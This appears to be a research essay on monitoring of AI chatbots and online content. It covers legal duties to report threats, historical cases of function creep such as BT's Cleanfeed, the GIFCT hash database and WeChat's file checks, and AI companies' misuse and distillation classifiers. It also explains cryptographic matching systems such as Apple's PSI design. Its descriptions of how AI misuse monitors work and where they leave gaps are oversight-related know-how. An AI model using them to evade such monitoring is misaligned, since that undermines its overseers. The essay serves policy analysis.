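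The exception fits some of the reports better than others. Anthropic waited from Friday to Tuesday to tell the police about the man with the rifle, and the employee who spoke to them said he was not worried for his own safety but wanted the incident documented. That does not sound much like an emergency that couldn't wait. But the law has other exceptions, including for protecting the provider's rights and property and for users' consent, which companies usually claim to have obtained through their privacy policies.

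The monitoring that comes before a report is legal for a different reason. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, not from a company reading its own users' chats. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explains how courts have applied this "private search doctrine" to CSAM. Federal law requires providers to report abuse material they find, but expressly does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", since companies remain free not to search at all.

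If Congress instead ordered every AI company to scan its users' chats for plans of violence, courts might treat the scans as government searches carried out by the companies. Such a search normally requires a warrant based on suspicion of a particular person, which nobody could have for every user of ChatGPT. A defendant could ask the judge to exclude the chat and any evidence the police found because of it. The law might therefore make it harder to convict the dangerous people it was meant to catch. The same risk arises when officials push hard enough for a "voluntary" search, because courts can attribute a private search to the government if officials encouraged it or took part in it.

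In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank. Chatbot conversations could fall under that rule. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court declined to apply it to records of where a person's phone had been. The Court considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered, and whether people could avoid producing them. Chatbot conversations deserve more protection than location records on the first factor, because they contain people's thoughts directly. The last factor helps users least, as de Mello Barreto concedes, because typing a question is a deliberate act.

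### What a duty to report would change

Van Dort wants Congress to extend the CSAM model to threats. When a company's algorithms flag content as a serious threat, the company would have to send it to a central tipline, where experts would decide whether to call the police. This would take the hardest decisions away from companies that fear lawsuits, and from Anthropic, which is sometimes itself the target of threats. A central body would also see more than any single company can. At present, a user banned from one service can move to another, and the second company may never learn why the first one banned them.

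The word "algorithms" is a serious flaw in the proposal. Most automated flags for rare dangers are wrong, and today a company's reviewers discard the obvious mistakes before the company shares anything outside. If flags went straight to a tipline, it would receive the private conversations of a great many innocent people. A better version would make the duty begin only once a human reviewer has judged the threat serious.

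That version would preserve the reviewers' judgement, but it might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had people review the posts and then decided against a referral. Van Dort admits that a mandatory rule may not settle such cases. It would also extend a duty designed for abuse images, which are illegal wherever they appear, to violent text, which can be a crime, a joke or a line from a screenplay depending on context. Federal law allows fines of up to $850,000 for the largest providers if they fail to report CSAM. If similar penalties applied to threats, a cautious company would report anything doubtful, and many of the tipline's reports might soon describe no crime, as is already true of about half the reports sent to the German police.

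De Mello Barreto points out that requiring companies to report whatever they find, without requiring them to look, also gives them a perverse incentive not to look. A company could also move its models onto users' own devices or develop encryption that prevents it from reading the chats. Stricter duties and higher fines strengthen this incentive, though a company that stopped looking would still have to answer to the public after the next shooting.

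Record-keeping is a possible alternative. Since 1970 American banks have had to keep records of customers' transactions and report some of them. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records. De Mello Barreto suggests how a similar rule for AI might work. Automated systems would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. Companies would delete the data after a fixed period, the police could not use it for lesser crimes, and an independent board would check whether the criteria were widening, which is how a monitor's scope usually changes. Such a rule would do little about a lone gunman, because it deliberately excludes ordinary violence.

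The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty of the kind Van Dort wants. It requires online platforms to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of a serious threat to someone's life or safety. The Act was written for platforms that host users' posts, so it is debatable how far it covers a private chat with a model.

North American lawmakers in 2026 have mostly not addressed whether AI companies must report threats to the police. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's government threatened to regulate chatbots if companies could not show that they had proper safeguards. By September, twelve US states had passed laws on "companion" chatbots, which hold continuing conversations with their users. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson,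 2026) lists the themes that the laws share: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, having a protocol for users in crisis, and not passing a chatbot off as a licensed professional. The shared themes do not include a duty to report threats to the police.

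## The historical record of function creep

Courts, journalists and researchers have recorded how several older monitoring systems spread to new purposes, but not everyone counts the same events as function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, notes that hundreds of publications use the term every year, although nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system properly does.

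Function creep occurs when a system starts doing something different in kind, but through steps small enough that nobody treats them as a new decision. This separates it from ordinary innovation. Koops argues that people object both to the change and to the failure to admit that it needs discussion. Dahl's study of forensic DNA databases uses a looser definition, under which any addition to a technology's use can count, even one that a parliament openly voted for.

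Four questions help to sort the cases: what purpose the people responsible stated at the start, what they or others added, who decided to add it, and whether the public or a legislature agreed. A case fits Koops's definition best when neither the public nor a legislature agreed to the addition.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues against treating function creep as an exception, because developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. This fits text classifiers, which their owners can retrain for new categories. But even if all repurposing is normal, we still need a way to distinguish the changes people accepted from those they never heard about.

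### A filter for child abuse sites, used against piracy

In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, launched Cleanfeed, which stopped its customers from reaching child abuse websites on a list kept by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). Six film companies later asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped paying members download pirated films, and won in July 2011 (*Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation and others -v- British Telecommunications PLC*). *Court Requires ISP to Block Access to Site Providing Links to Pirated Movies* (Prosser, 2011) reports that BT decided not to appeal.

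McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, quotes a BT director who said in 2004 that if the pressure to widen Cleanfeed became too great, the company "would simply cancel the project". By 2011 that was no longer realistic, because cancelling would have given customers access to the child abuse sites that Cleanfeed blocked, and the court could still have ordered BT to block the Newzbin2 site.

Having a working filter also weakened BT's defence. A film industry representative said the studios chose BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology. BT would have struggled to argue that its obligations would be unclear or the work too difficult, because the order, in the judge's words, "merely requires BT to implement an existing technical solution".

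McIntyre's conclusion that function creep was inevitable once Cleanfeed existed goes too far. The power the court used dated from 2003, a year before Cleanfeed, so the studios could have asked for a block even if BT had never built a filter. They also had to win a separate case against the original Newzbin first. Cleanfeed made the order cheap to carry out and hard to resist, but we don't know whether a court would have refused it without Cleanfeed.

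BT warned the judge that many similar blocking requests would follow. The judge thought the effort and expense would lead rights holders to pursue only the worst offenders, according to *NewzBin2* (2011), a note in an intellectual property journal. In 2014 the makers of luxury goods asked for blocks on websites selling counterfeits. The copyright law didn't cover trade marks, so they relied on the courts' general power to grant injunctions, according to 5RB's *Supreme Court win for ISPs in web-blocking costs case*.

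The courts granted those blocks too, but with limits. Open Rights Group's *Victory on Supreme Court web blocking judgement* says the courts accepted the group's argument that blocking orders should expire after two years. In 2018 the Supreme Court made the brand owners pay the cost of carrying out each order. They did not have to pay for the blocking systems, because the providers already ran these to block child abuse images and offer parental controls (Kluwer Trademark Blog, 2018).

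Judges made these decisions at the request of private companies. Regulations implementing an EU directive gave courts the power to issue blocking orders in copyright cases, but no legislature had decided that the child abuse filter should be used to enforce copyright. In August 2011, the month after the judgment, the government dropped its own plans to block websites under a 2010 Act.

### From abuse images to terrorist propaganda

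Image matching spread from child abuse images to extremist material without a court order. Since 2008 NCMEC has offered internet companies its list of hashes of known child abuse images. In June 2016 Hany Farid, who had helped develop PhotoDNA, and the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, presented a similar tool for extremist images, video and audio.

That December, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist content. Vice described it as the first attempt by companies to use this kind of technology against such content. According to The World (2017), each company would apply its own definition of terrorist content when it found a match. Farid himself was cautious and called for complete transparency.

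The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, warned that the database was "a new point of centralized control" that governments would try to exploit. It also pointed out that publishing child abuse images is illegal in any context, whereas the meaning of a terrorist video depends on who shows it and why. A recruiter and a news programme can use the same clip, for example.

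The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, now runs the database. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) explains that a match lets a company find content that another member has removed and check it against its own rules, without either company sharing user data. In 2021 GIFCT decided to widen the database to include attackers' manifestos, among other things, because its earlier focus on groups listed by the United Nations had left out much far-right violence. The reason was sensible, but the change also shows how a category with unclear boundaries can grow.

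The companies made and announced these decisions themselves, without a vote by any legislature. The matching technique was first used for copyright claims, according to Sophos' *Are Google and Facebook to block extremist content with automatic hashing?* (2016). It spread easily to other uses because unwanted content has "no technically unique characteristics" that set it apart from harmless content, as Kamara, Knodel and colleagues write in *Outside Looking In* (2021).

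The companies extended image matching to terrorist images by making a separate list, so NCMEC's list of abuse images kept its original purpose. Whether this counts as function creep depends on whether the term is applied to the matching technique or to NCMEC's list.

### How WeChat used foreign users' files

The Chinese messaging app WeChat censors political content for users who registered with a mainland Chinese phone number. Users who registered with other numbers could send each other the same content, so they had no reason to think anyone was checking it.

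Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), by Jeffrey Knockel and colleagues at the University of Toronto, showed that WeChat was examining files sent between accounts registered outside China and using the results to censor accounts registered in China. At the time, WeChat could not judge a new document quickly enough to block it the first time someone sent it. It examined the document afterwards and, if it found forbidden content, added the file's hash to a list so that it could block later copies immediately. If WeChat blocked a document the first time someone sent it to a Chinese account, it must have examined that document earlier.

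The researchers sent three documents mentioning Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, among three WeChat accounts with Canadian phone numbers. When they then sent the same documents to a group that included a Chinese account, WeChat blocked all three documents immediately. It had not immediately blocked any of the more than 100 other documents they had sent directly to a Chinese account.

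Images were harder to test because WeChat could sometimes recognise a new one at once. The researchers therefore compared two sets of 60 copies of a cartoon about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, one of which they had first sent between the Canadian accounts. WeChat blocked all 60 copies in that set and 49 in the other. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments.

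Users outside China were thus helping to build a censorship list for users inside it. Tencent, WeChat's owner, did not explain this in its public policies or in its answers to the researchers' requests for their own data. This is the clearest case of a hidden use, but Tencent may not have changed how it used the data. It may have designed the system this way from the beginning, and the tests were all run in late 2019, so they cannot establish when the practice started.

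### What the police wanted

In 2022 officials from Europol, the EU's police agency, met a senior European Commission official to discuss the proposed law on scanning for CSAM. According to minutes quoted in Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, Europol's position was that "all data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement". Europol also proposed using the scanning technology to look for other kinds of content and said it needed good data to train algorithms. The news outlet Balkan Insight uncovered the request in 2023, according to Techdirt's *Europol Tells EU Commission*.

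Europol replied that it needed the right data to protect the public from serious crime and that its talks with the Commission had been entirely legitimate, according to Techzine's *Europol sought unlimited access to data from chat services*. An agency may tell lawmakers what it would like. This isn't a case of function creep, because the law has not passed and nobody has granted Europol's request. But it shows that an official body wanted a scanner for child abuse to do more before the scanner existed.

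Europol tried to put data it already held to a new use. After the police broke into Encrochat and two similar services, Europol's main job was to pass the messages to national forces. Computer Weekly reports that it also copied the data for its own analysis and planned to run seven machine learning models over the more than 60 million Encrochat messages. The EU's data protection supervisor inspected the project in September 2021 and found almost no documents from the development period showing how the agency had monitored the models' training. Development stopped, and Europol never used the models in its operations. The supervisor's intervention only delayed this kind of work, because a new law in June 2022 widened the agency's powers and gave it a basis for developing AI.

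Sometimes lawmakers make the whole change openly. The EU set up Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to work out which country should handle each claim. Techdirt's *Classic Function Creep As EU Police May Gain Access To Asylum Seekers* (2012) criticised a plan to let the police search it. Asylum seekers had no vote when EU lawmakers approved police access in 2013. The access began in 2015. This is plainly function creep under Dahl's definition, but it is doubtful under Koops's because the change was not imperceptible.

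| System | Stated purpose | What was added | Who decided | Public or legislative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanfeed | Blocking child abuse sites | Blocking pirate sites | A court | Only to copyright injunctions in general |
| Image matching by online platforms | Finding known abuse images | Finding terrorist content | Companies | None |
| WeChat's file checks | Not explained to foreign users | Use of their files for censorship in China | Tencent | None |
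| Encrochat data at Europol | Passing evidence to national police | Developing AI models | Europol | A law afterwards allowed such work in general |
| Eurodac | Assigning asylum claims | Police searches | EU lawmakers | Yes |

### Lists that kept their purpose and a database that shrank

NCMEC's hash list has served one purpose for 18 years, and the IWF's has done so for about 11. The IWF first built its list with images from the British Home Office's abuse database. Neither organisation is known to have deliberately added a different kind of content, such as political images.

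One likely reason is that possessing these images is a crime almost everywhere, so the category has a clearer boundary than "terrorist content" and companies have little room to argue about what belongs in it. Another is that the lists belong to specialist organisations, which need permission to hold the images and would lose the companies' trust if they misused that permission.

A less comforting explanation is that nobody needed to change these lists. Companies that wanted to match terrorist videos made another list, and the film studios needed only BT's filter, not the IWF's list of websites. We can't tell from these cases which explanation matters most. Outsiders can't inspect the lists, so they might not know if one had changed.

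People can notice some of a monitor's mistakes when it has a visible effect. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) put a Wikipedia page on its blocking list because the page showed an album cover with a naked girl. People in Britain found they could not read the page or edit Wikipedia normally, and the IWF reversed its decision within days. This was a disputed judgement about child abuse images rather than function creep, but people would not have complained so quickly about a system that only kept records they couldn't see.

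Institutions can also cut a system back. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not keep the DNA of people without convictions indefinitely, and Parliament then changed the law. Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending?* describes how the British government destroyed about 7.75 million DNA samples and deleted about 1.77 million profiles from police records between December 2012 and September 2013. The court and Parliament reversed years of growth, but they limited whose data the police kept more than what the police could do with it.

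The EU narrowed its exemption for CSAM scanning when renewing it in July 2026, but less than the European Parliament had first wanted. Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that Parliament accepted it could not easily require court approval for scanning and asked only to exclude encrypted messages.

### Protecting AI companies from competitors

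AI companies have a commercial reason to widen their monitoring. A rival can ask a leading model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Distillation costs far less than developing the same abilities independently, and the companies' terms of service forbid it.

In a February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had built several classifiers to recognise this kind of traffic. They look for patterns across many requests, whereas a weapons classifier can often work from a single exchange.

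Anthropic argued that copied models may lack the original's safeguards and so help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. That is a real safety concern. But the company would want to stop competitors from copying Claude even if every copy were safe, so this monitoring protects its business as well as the public.

Whether this is function creep depends on what counts as the system. Anthropic announced the new classifiers publicly, and there is no evidence that it turned its weapons classifiers against competitors. The case resembles the terrorist hash list, a new tool that companies built with a familiar technique. The restriction on frontier AI research in Claude Fable 5 fits Koops's definition better, because users could not at first see that a safeguard was interfering with their work. Koops recommends that operators regularly review such changes and explain why they fit the system's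 purpose.

Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for copying may also need the same records. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days because some misuse shows up only over many requests. The page gives misuse as the reason for keeping the data and does not mention competitors. But some copying also shows up only over many requests, and the same records could easily serve to detect it.

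### Courts and police ask for the chats

In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether users had obtained their articles through the chatbot. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, and most of those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

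The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that nearly all the chats were irrelevant to the case. Removing names helps, but what people tell chatbots about their jobs, families and illnesses can still identify them.

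In both the Cleanfeed and New York cases, copyright owners used an existing, general legal power to reach something that a company had for another reason. The New York chats were ordinary logs, not the files of a misuse monitor, but a court could demand flagged chats in the same way. Flagged chats may be available for much longer, since Anthropic can keep the text of a flagged consumer chat for up to two years.

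Police can use warrants to get user data from AI companies. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal warrant to obtain information from OpenAI about a user because of his prompts. Investigators were trying to identify a man they suspected of running child abuse websites. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Investigators used the warrant to seek the identity of the person who had typed those prompts.

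A judge approved this search for a particular suspect, and most people would probably support it. It was also a new use of the records, because no monitor had flagged the prompts and nothing in them was forbidden. The same kind of warrant could identify the author of a leaked document or an anonymous political pamphlet if the police knew one of the author's prompts.

Monitoring increases this exposure when it is the reason for keeping data. OpenAI said that the 2025 preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers and so has none to preserve. Anthropic normally refuses that arrangement for its most capable models so that it can look for misuse, though some eligible businesses can get a temporary exception. Where the 30-day rule applies, a court can order Anthropic to keep or hand over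 conversations that it would not otherwise have stored.

### Why these cases do not give a probability

We cannot estimate from these examples how likely the next monitor is to expand beyond its original purpose, because nobody has counted how many comparable systems exist. If there are ten, the five in the table mean that function creep affects half of them, but if there are a thousand, it affects one in 200. The known cases are also a skewed sample. They all came to light because somebody noticed the expansion and objected, while a monitor that does the same job for twenty years gives journalists little to write about.

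The count may also be too low. Researchers discovered WeChat's use of foreign files only by designing an experiment to find it, and the experiment worked only because WeChat visibly blocked files for its Chinese users. It would not have detected a system that recorded content without blocking anything. There is no reason to think that the two errors, one raising the count and the other lowering it, cancel out.

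A better estimate would need a list of monitoring systems drawn up at launch, before anyone knew how they would develop, and a check on all of them years later, late enough to catch slow changes in their use. Seven years passed between the launch of Cleanfeed and the Newzbin2 order, as did between the launch of PhotoDNA and the terrorist hash list. Eurodac began operating in 2003, ten years before lawmakers opened it to the police. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, so it is too early to be reassured if their scope seems stable.

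The cases are much better evidence of how a monitor's uses expand. A court can order a company to use what it already has, a company can apply a proven technique to a new problem, and a legislature can permit a use that was previously unlawful. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) adds that surveillance can also grow when a technology becomes more capable or when lawmakers weaken its safeguards. All of these could happen to an AI misuse monitor, and courts have already issued orders to OpenAI over stored chats.

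Some of these routes are more visible than others. Court orders and new laws usually produce public documents, but a company may rewrite its text classifier's rules without publishing anything. Outsiders are therefore likely to miss the easiest kind of expansion to carry out.

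## Matching systems built to limit what is revealed

BT once said it would cancel its filter rather than let others widen it, but it did not keep that promise after a court case. Cryptographers have tried to replace such promises with software that stops a company from seeing more than the design allows. The most detailed attempt is Apple's photo scanner. Apple abandoned it, so there is no evidence of how well it works in use, but its published design shows which limits software can enforce and which still depend on people.

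### Comparing photos with a hidden list

Apple wanted to find listed images without looking through everyone's photos. It also wanted to hide the list, because offenders who could test pictures against it would learn which ones they could share undetected. Private set intersection, a family of methods for this problem, lets two parties find out which items their sets have in common without showing each other the rest.

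*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's version. Apple first "blinds" the list by turning each hash into a number, multiplying it by a secret number held only on its servers, and putting the result in a table. Every phone receives the same table with its operating system. The owner can see the table but cannot tell which images are in it.

When the owner uploads a photo, the phone computes the photo's hash, which determines the two places in the table where a match would be. The phone can't tell whether the entries there match. It combines each entry with random numbers to make a key, and uses the keys to encrypt a small package of data about the photo, called a safety voucher. Apple can work out a key only if that entry was made from the photo's hash.

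Small numbers show how this works for one entry. Suppose a listed image has the number 5 and Apple's secret multiplier is 7, so the table contains 35. The phone also receives the 7, which the real system disguises. It picks two random numbers, 3 and 4, and calculates:

key = 3 × 35 + 4 × 7 = 133

Along with the voucher, the phone sends Apple a clue calculated from the photo's own number. If the photo is the listed image, the clue is:

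clue = 3 × 5 + 4 = 19

Apple multiplies 19 by 7 and gets 133, the key that opens the voucher. If the photo's number is 6, the clue is 22, so Apple gets 154. That is the wrong key, and the voucher stays locked.

In this example anyone could see the 7. The real system uses points on an elliptic curve instead of ordinary numbers, and its security proof assumes that nobody without the secret multiplier can tell a blinded hash from a random point.

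The cryptography compares only the codes computed from pictures. Bhowmick and colleagues require their protocol to have no false positives, meaning that a code missing from the list never opens a voucher. But a harmless photo's voucher still opens if NeuralHash gives the photo the same code as a listed image.

A larger gap was that Apple held the keys to its customers' iCloud photos in 2021, so it could have opened the photos on its servers. The protocol limited what the scanner would reveal to Apple, but it would have limited what Apple could see overall only if the company had also given up those keys.

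### A key that thirty matches cannot rebuild

Each voucher held a low-resolution copy of the photo inside a second locked package, so opening one voucher would not have shown Apple the photo. One key opened all these packages from the same account. Apple's servers did not have that key, but each matching voucher would have given them one piece of it.

This method is called threshold secret sharing. Suppose the key is 12 and any two pieces should be enough to recover it. The phone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 12, with a random slope, say 5:

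y = 12 + 5x

Each piece is a point on the line, such as (1, 17) or (2, 22). Someone with both points can see that the line rises by 5 at each step, so its height at zero, which is the key, must be 12. Someone with only the first point can't rule out any key, because a line through that point can cross the axis at any height. A key of 3 fits with a slope of 14, and a key of 100 fits with a slope of −83.

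A curve with more bends takes more points to determine. Apple's protocol requires one more piece than the threshold, so with a threshold of 30, Apple needs 31 matches. With 30 matches, it knows no more about the key than with none. This is much stronger than telling staff to wait, because no employee can make an exception for one suspect without changing the software.

The limit still depends on what counts as a separate match. If a user copies the same picture from a USB stick to two devices, the copies will probably get different identifiers and count twice. Bhowmick and colleagues say a mechanism outside the cryptography handles these duplicates.

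Most forms of private set intersection would reveal each match. Apple's variant, which Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) describes as new, reveals the contents only above the threshold. That alone would have let Apple's servers count the vouchers whose outer lock opened and single out a customer with five, so the phone would also have added decoys that open like real matches but contain only noise. The servers could have told the two apart only after the account passed the threshold.

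Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* rightly objects that Bhowmick and colleagues never say how much uncertainty the decoys create. Apple also overstated the protection when it claimed that below the threshold its servers would "learn nothing about any of the user's photos". When a voucher stays locked, Apple learns that the photo almost certainly isn't on the list. That hardly matters if the list contains only abuse images, but if the list contained a leaked document, the same information would help a government rule out suspects.

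### Two jurisdictions and a published fingerprint

Apple could not legally inspect the images behind the hashes, so it assumed in its security review that wrong hashes might get onto the list by mistake or through coercion. Its first protection was to require each hash to come from two jurisdictions. Apple would discard a hash that came only from NCMEC, or only from two American organisations.

This rule protects against one careless employee, one hacked organisation or one government acting alone. It would also have made it harder to carry out the attack that exposes visitors to a chosen place, because the attacker would have to get thousands of images past two organisations. However, the scanner would miss genuine abuse images that only one organisation had found.

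Apple's rule offers no protection if the organisations copy each other's lists, because an entry that one of them wrongly accepts will then appear on the other's list too. The single worldwide list that Levy and Robinson propose would also leave the rule with nothing to filter out, since every organisation would hold the same entries.

Cryptography does not enforce the rule about two jurisdictions. Apple would have combined the lists itself, and its table had spare places filled with random points that look exactly like blinded hashes. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could secretly add extra hashes there. They say Apple deals with this through measures outside the protocol.

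One of those measures was a root hash, a fingerprint of the whole table that changes if any entry changes. Apple planned to publish the root hash for each version of the operating system, and users could have compared it with the one on their phones. If outsiders had confirmed that phones calculated it correctly, Apple could not have secretly given one dissident a different list. Levy and Robinson also propose tying each search to the published root hash, so that a search against an altered list would fail.

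But the root hash also changes whenever someone adds newly found abuse images, so users can learn from a new one only that the list has changed. Apple therefore planned to let auditors confirm, at its offices, that the table contained only the hashes the organisations had in common. The auditors would not have needed to see any images. They could have detected a hash that Apple had added, but not a wrong hash that two organisations had both supplied.

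Educated Guesswork points out that Apple's claims about verification depend on outsiders being able to take the phone's software apart, and attackers can do the same. Its post *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning* discusses whether Apple should have used a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes. Nobody could then have crafted a different image to match, but an edited copy of a known image would have gone undetected. Using a cryptographic hash therefore makes sense only if few of the images in circulation have been altered, and Educated Guesswork reports knowing of no public data on that.

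### The researchers who warned against their own system

In *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, Princeton researchers Kulshrestha and Mayer (2021) also designed several ways to match images in encrypted messages against a list. Some versions hide the list from users and don't tell them about matches. One version can recognise codes that are close but not identical, according to *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, slides from a talk to the IETF, an internet standards body. The server learns the result for each image, without waiting for a threshold.

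Privately checking whether an image's code is close to any in a list of a million takes about 27 seconds, so checking twenty photos would take nine minutes. The protocol also misses almost 17% of slightly altered copies on average. Kulshrestha and Mayer call their designs practical for mobile phones, but that seems overstated for this one.

Apple's protocol requires less work because it counts only identical codes as matches. A longer list does not add to the phone's work on each photo, but it does enlarge the table stored on the phone. Each entry takes about 32 bytes, so a list of a million hashes would need more than 30 megabytes on every phone.

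In August 2021, two weeks after Apple's announcement, Kulshrestha and Mayer wrote in the Washington Post that they had built a similar system and concluded it was dangerous, because a service could replace the list without its users knowing.

Their warning deserves attention because they had a strong incentive to promote their own invention. It was a judgement about what companies and governments would do with a working system, not the discovery of a mathematical flaw in either one, and it rests on the same forecast as *Bugs in our Pockets*. Kulshrestha, Mayer and Scheffler (2022) later told the US government that privacy technology urgently needed research on transparency and accountability.

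### Proving something about a secret list

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer then did some of that research themselves. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), they designed three checks that the public could use on systems such as Apple's.

One check lets outside groups certify the list of hashes. Users could then verify that named groups had approved the hidden list on their phones, whereas under Apple's original plan they would have had to trust Apple or its auditors about where the hashes came from. A company could not add a hash without getting the groups' approval or losing the certificate. The groups could still be wrong or give in to pressure.

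Another check can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. Using the small numbers from before, suppose people worry about a protest picture with the number 6. Apple publishes 6 × 7 = 42, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same secret multiplier as in the table, without revealing the multiplier. Anyone can then check the two places where the picture could be and see that 42 isn't there. Such a proof would also cover the spare places in the table.

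It would cover only the pictures someone had asked about, so it could not reassure a person who photographs a protest tomorrow. A company also could not offer it for every picture, because an offender could submit abuse images and learn from the company's refusals which ones were on the list.

Under the third check, users eventually find out about false matches. Apple's protocol hid all matches from users, again to stop people from testing the list. The San Francisco father whom Google reported learned of the police investigation from a letter ten months later, so even late notice would have been an improvement for him. But if someone had put a protest picture on the list, a match with it might count as correct, and the user might never be told.

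Scheffler and colleagues describe their methods as practical and efficient. Their software, CITP's *public-verification* (2021), includes code for benchmarking the methods on Apple's system. They accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it.

### Warning the user instead of reporting them

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes a design by Google researchers in which the phone warns its user about a known harmful file or blocks it, but does not automatically report anyone. Each entry on the list of harmful files has a digital signature from the organisation that supplied it. The phone also receives proof that every other device has the same list.

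If the user thinks a file should not be on the list, they can take the evidence to a judge, a journalist or anyone else they trust, who can verify it without special access. An organisation could still list a lawful file, but a user who found the entry could prove who was responsible. Apple's plan gave users no such way to catch a bad entry.

The design uses cryptographic hashes to prevent forced matches, so it misses altered copies. Thomas and colleagues also don't try to stop users who modify the app. Their system is therefore much better suited to detecting scams and malware, which users want protection from, than to catching people who deliberately trade abuse images. They take no position on whether anyone should deploy it.

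### What the guarantees leave open

| Guarantee | Whom it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded list | Users, who cannot read or test it | Whether the right images are on it |
| Private set intersection | The provider, which can open only matching vouchers | Photos the provider can read in other ways |
| Threshold secret sharing | The provider, which needs 31 matches | An update that lowers the number |
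| Two jurisdictions | List keepers, and any government acting alone | Governments acting together, or a provider that drops the rule |
| Published root hash | The provider, which cannot secretly give one user a different list | What is on the list |
| Certification by outside groups | The provider and the list keepers | Groups that are mistaken or under pressure |
| Proof that a picture is absent | The provider and the list keepers | Pictures nobody asked about |
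| Late notice of false matches | The provider | Matches with images that should not be on the list |
| Signed entries that users can contest | List keepers | Altered copies and modified apps |

Cryptography can make a phone use exactly the list that certain groups approved, but it cannot show that the list is just. It also cannot stop the company from installing a new list, or new software that no longer checks for approval. EDRi (2023), a European network of digital-rights groups, makes this objection to the EU's proposed scanning law, arguing that audits can address what is on the list but not lawmakers' temptation to use the same infrastructure for other purposes.

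The guarantees are still useful because they make secret changes harder. Function creep, as Koops defines it, happens through steps that people barely notice, and a company that needs outside signatures for a new list cannot take such steps alone. However, the guarantees would not have prevented the Cleanfeed order, which the film studios won in open court.

These comparisons also assume that somebody will scan encrypted content. Kamara and colleagues reviewed the available methods and found that user reports and analysis of metadata, such as how often an account sends messages, were the most likely to preserve privacy and security. They concluded that the other methods undermined encryption. A well-designed matching system may therefore be better than an unrestricted scanner but still worse than no scanner. User reports are less useful for monitoring AI misuse, because someone who asks a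 chatbot for help making a weapon is usually the only person in the conversation.

### Why these limits suit images better than text

Private set intersection works for known images because matching one only requires checking whether two codes are the same. A text classifier has to run a long calculation on the message itself. Software can do this on encrypted data, but it takes far more computing than comparing two codes. Thomas and colleagues say that finding new harmful content often requires classifiers, similarity matching or human review, which need direct access to the content or extra safeguards against false positives.

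Public checks are also much less useful when the system uses a classifier instead of a list of images. A company could publish a root hash of its classifier to prove that everyone's messages go through the same one. Outside groups could sign the hash too, but their signature would mean less, because examining a classifier's billions of numbers doesn't show which messages it will flag in the way that examining every image on a list shows what the list is for. The groups could approve the written rules and test the classifier on examples, which would give useful evidence of what it flags but not proof. A company could prove that one sentence scores below the threshold, but a slightly reworded version might score above it.

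Waiting for 31 matches makes sense for detecting people who collect abuse images, but not for detecting requests for help with a nerve agent, where a single answer may be enough to cause harm. It would also protect innocent people less well, because the same harmless interest can cause repeated mistaken flags. A nursing student who spends a term studying poisons could easily reach 31.

Alongside the photo scanner, Apple announced a feature that would use a classifier to warn children before they viewed or sent sexually explicit images in its Messages app. Because the classifier had to judge new pictures, Apple chose a different kind of limit and restricted what could happen after a flag. The phone would send nothing to Apple or the police, and the feature would not check images on adults' accounts. Parents could choose to be notified about a child under 13, but only if the child continued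 after two warnings. The worst result of a false alarm would be a parent checking an innocent photo on the child's phone.

An AI company could limit a text classifier in the same way, by letting it block an answer without reporting the user or keeping the message. The company could not simply copy Apple's other method and keep messages unreadable unless they matched something, because the model has to read a message to answer it.

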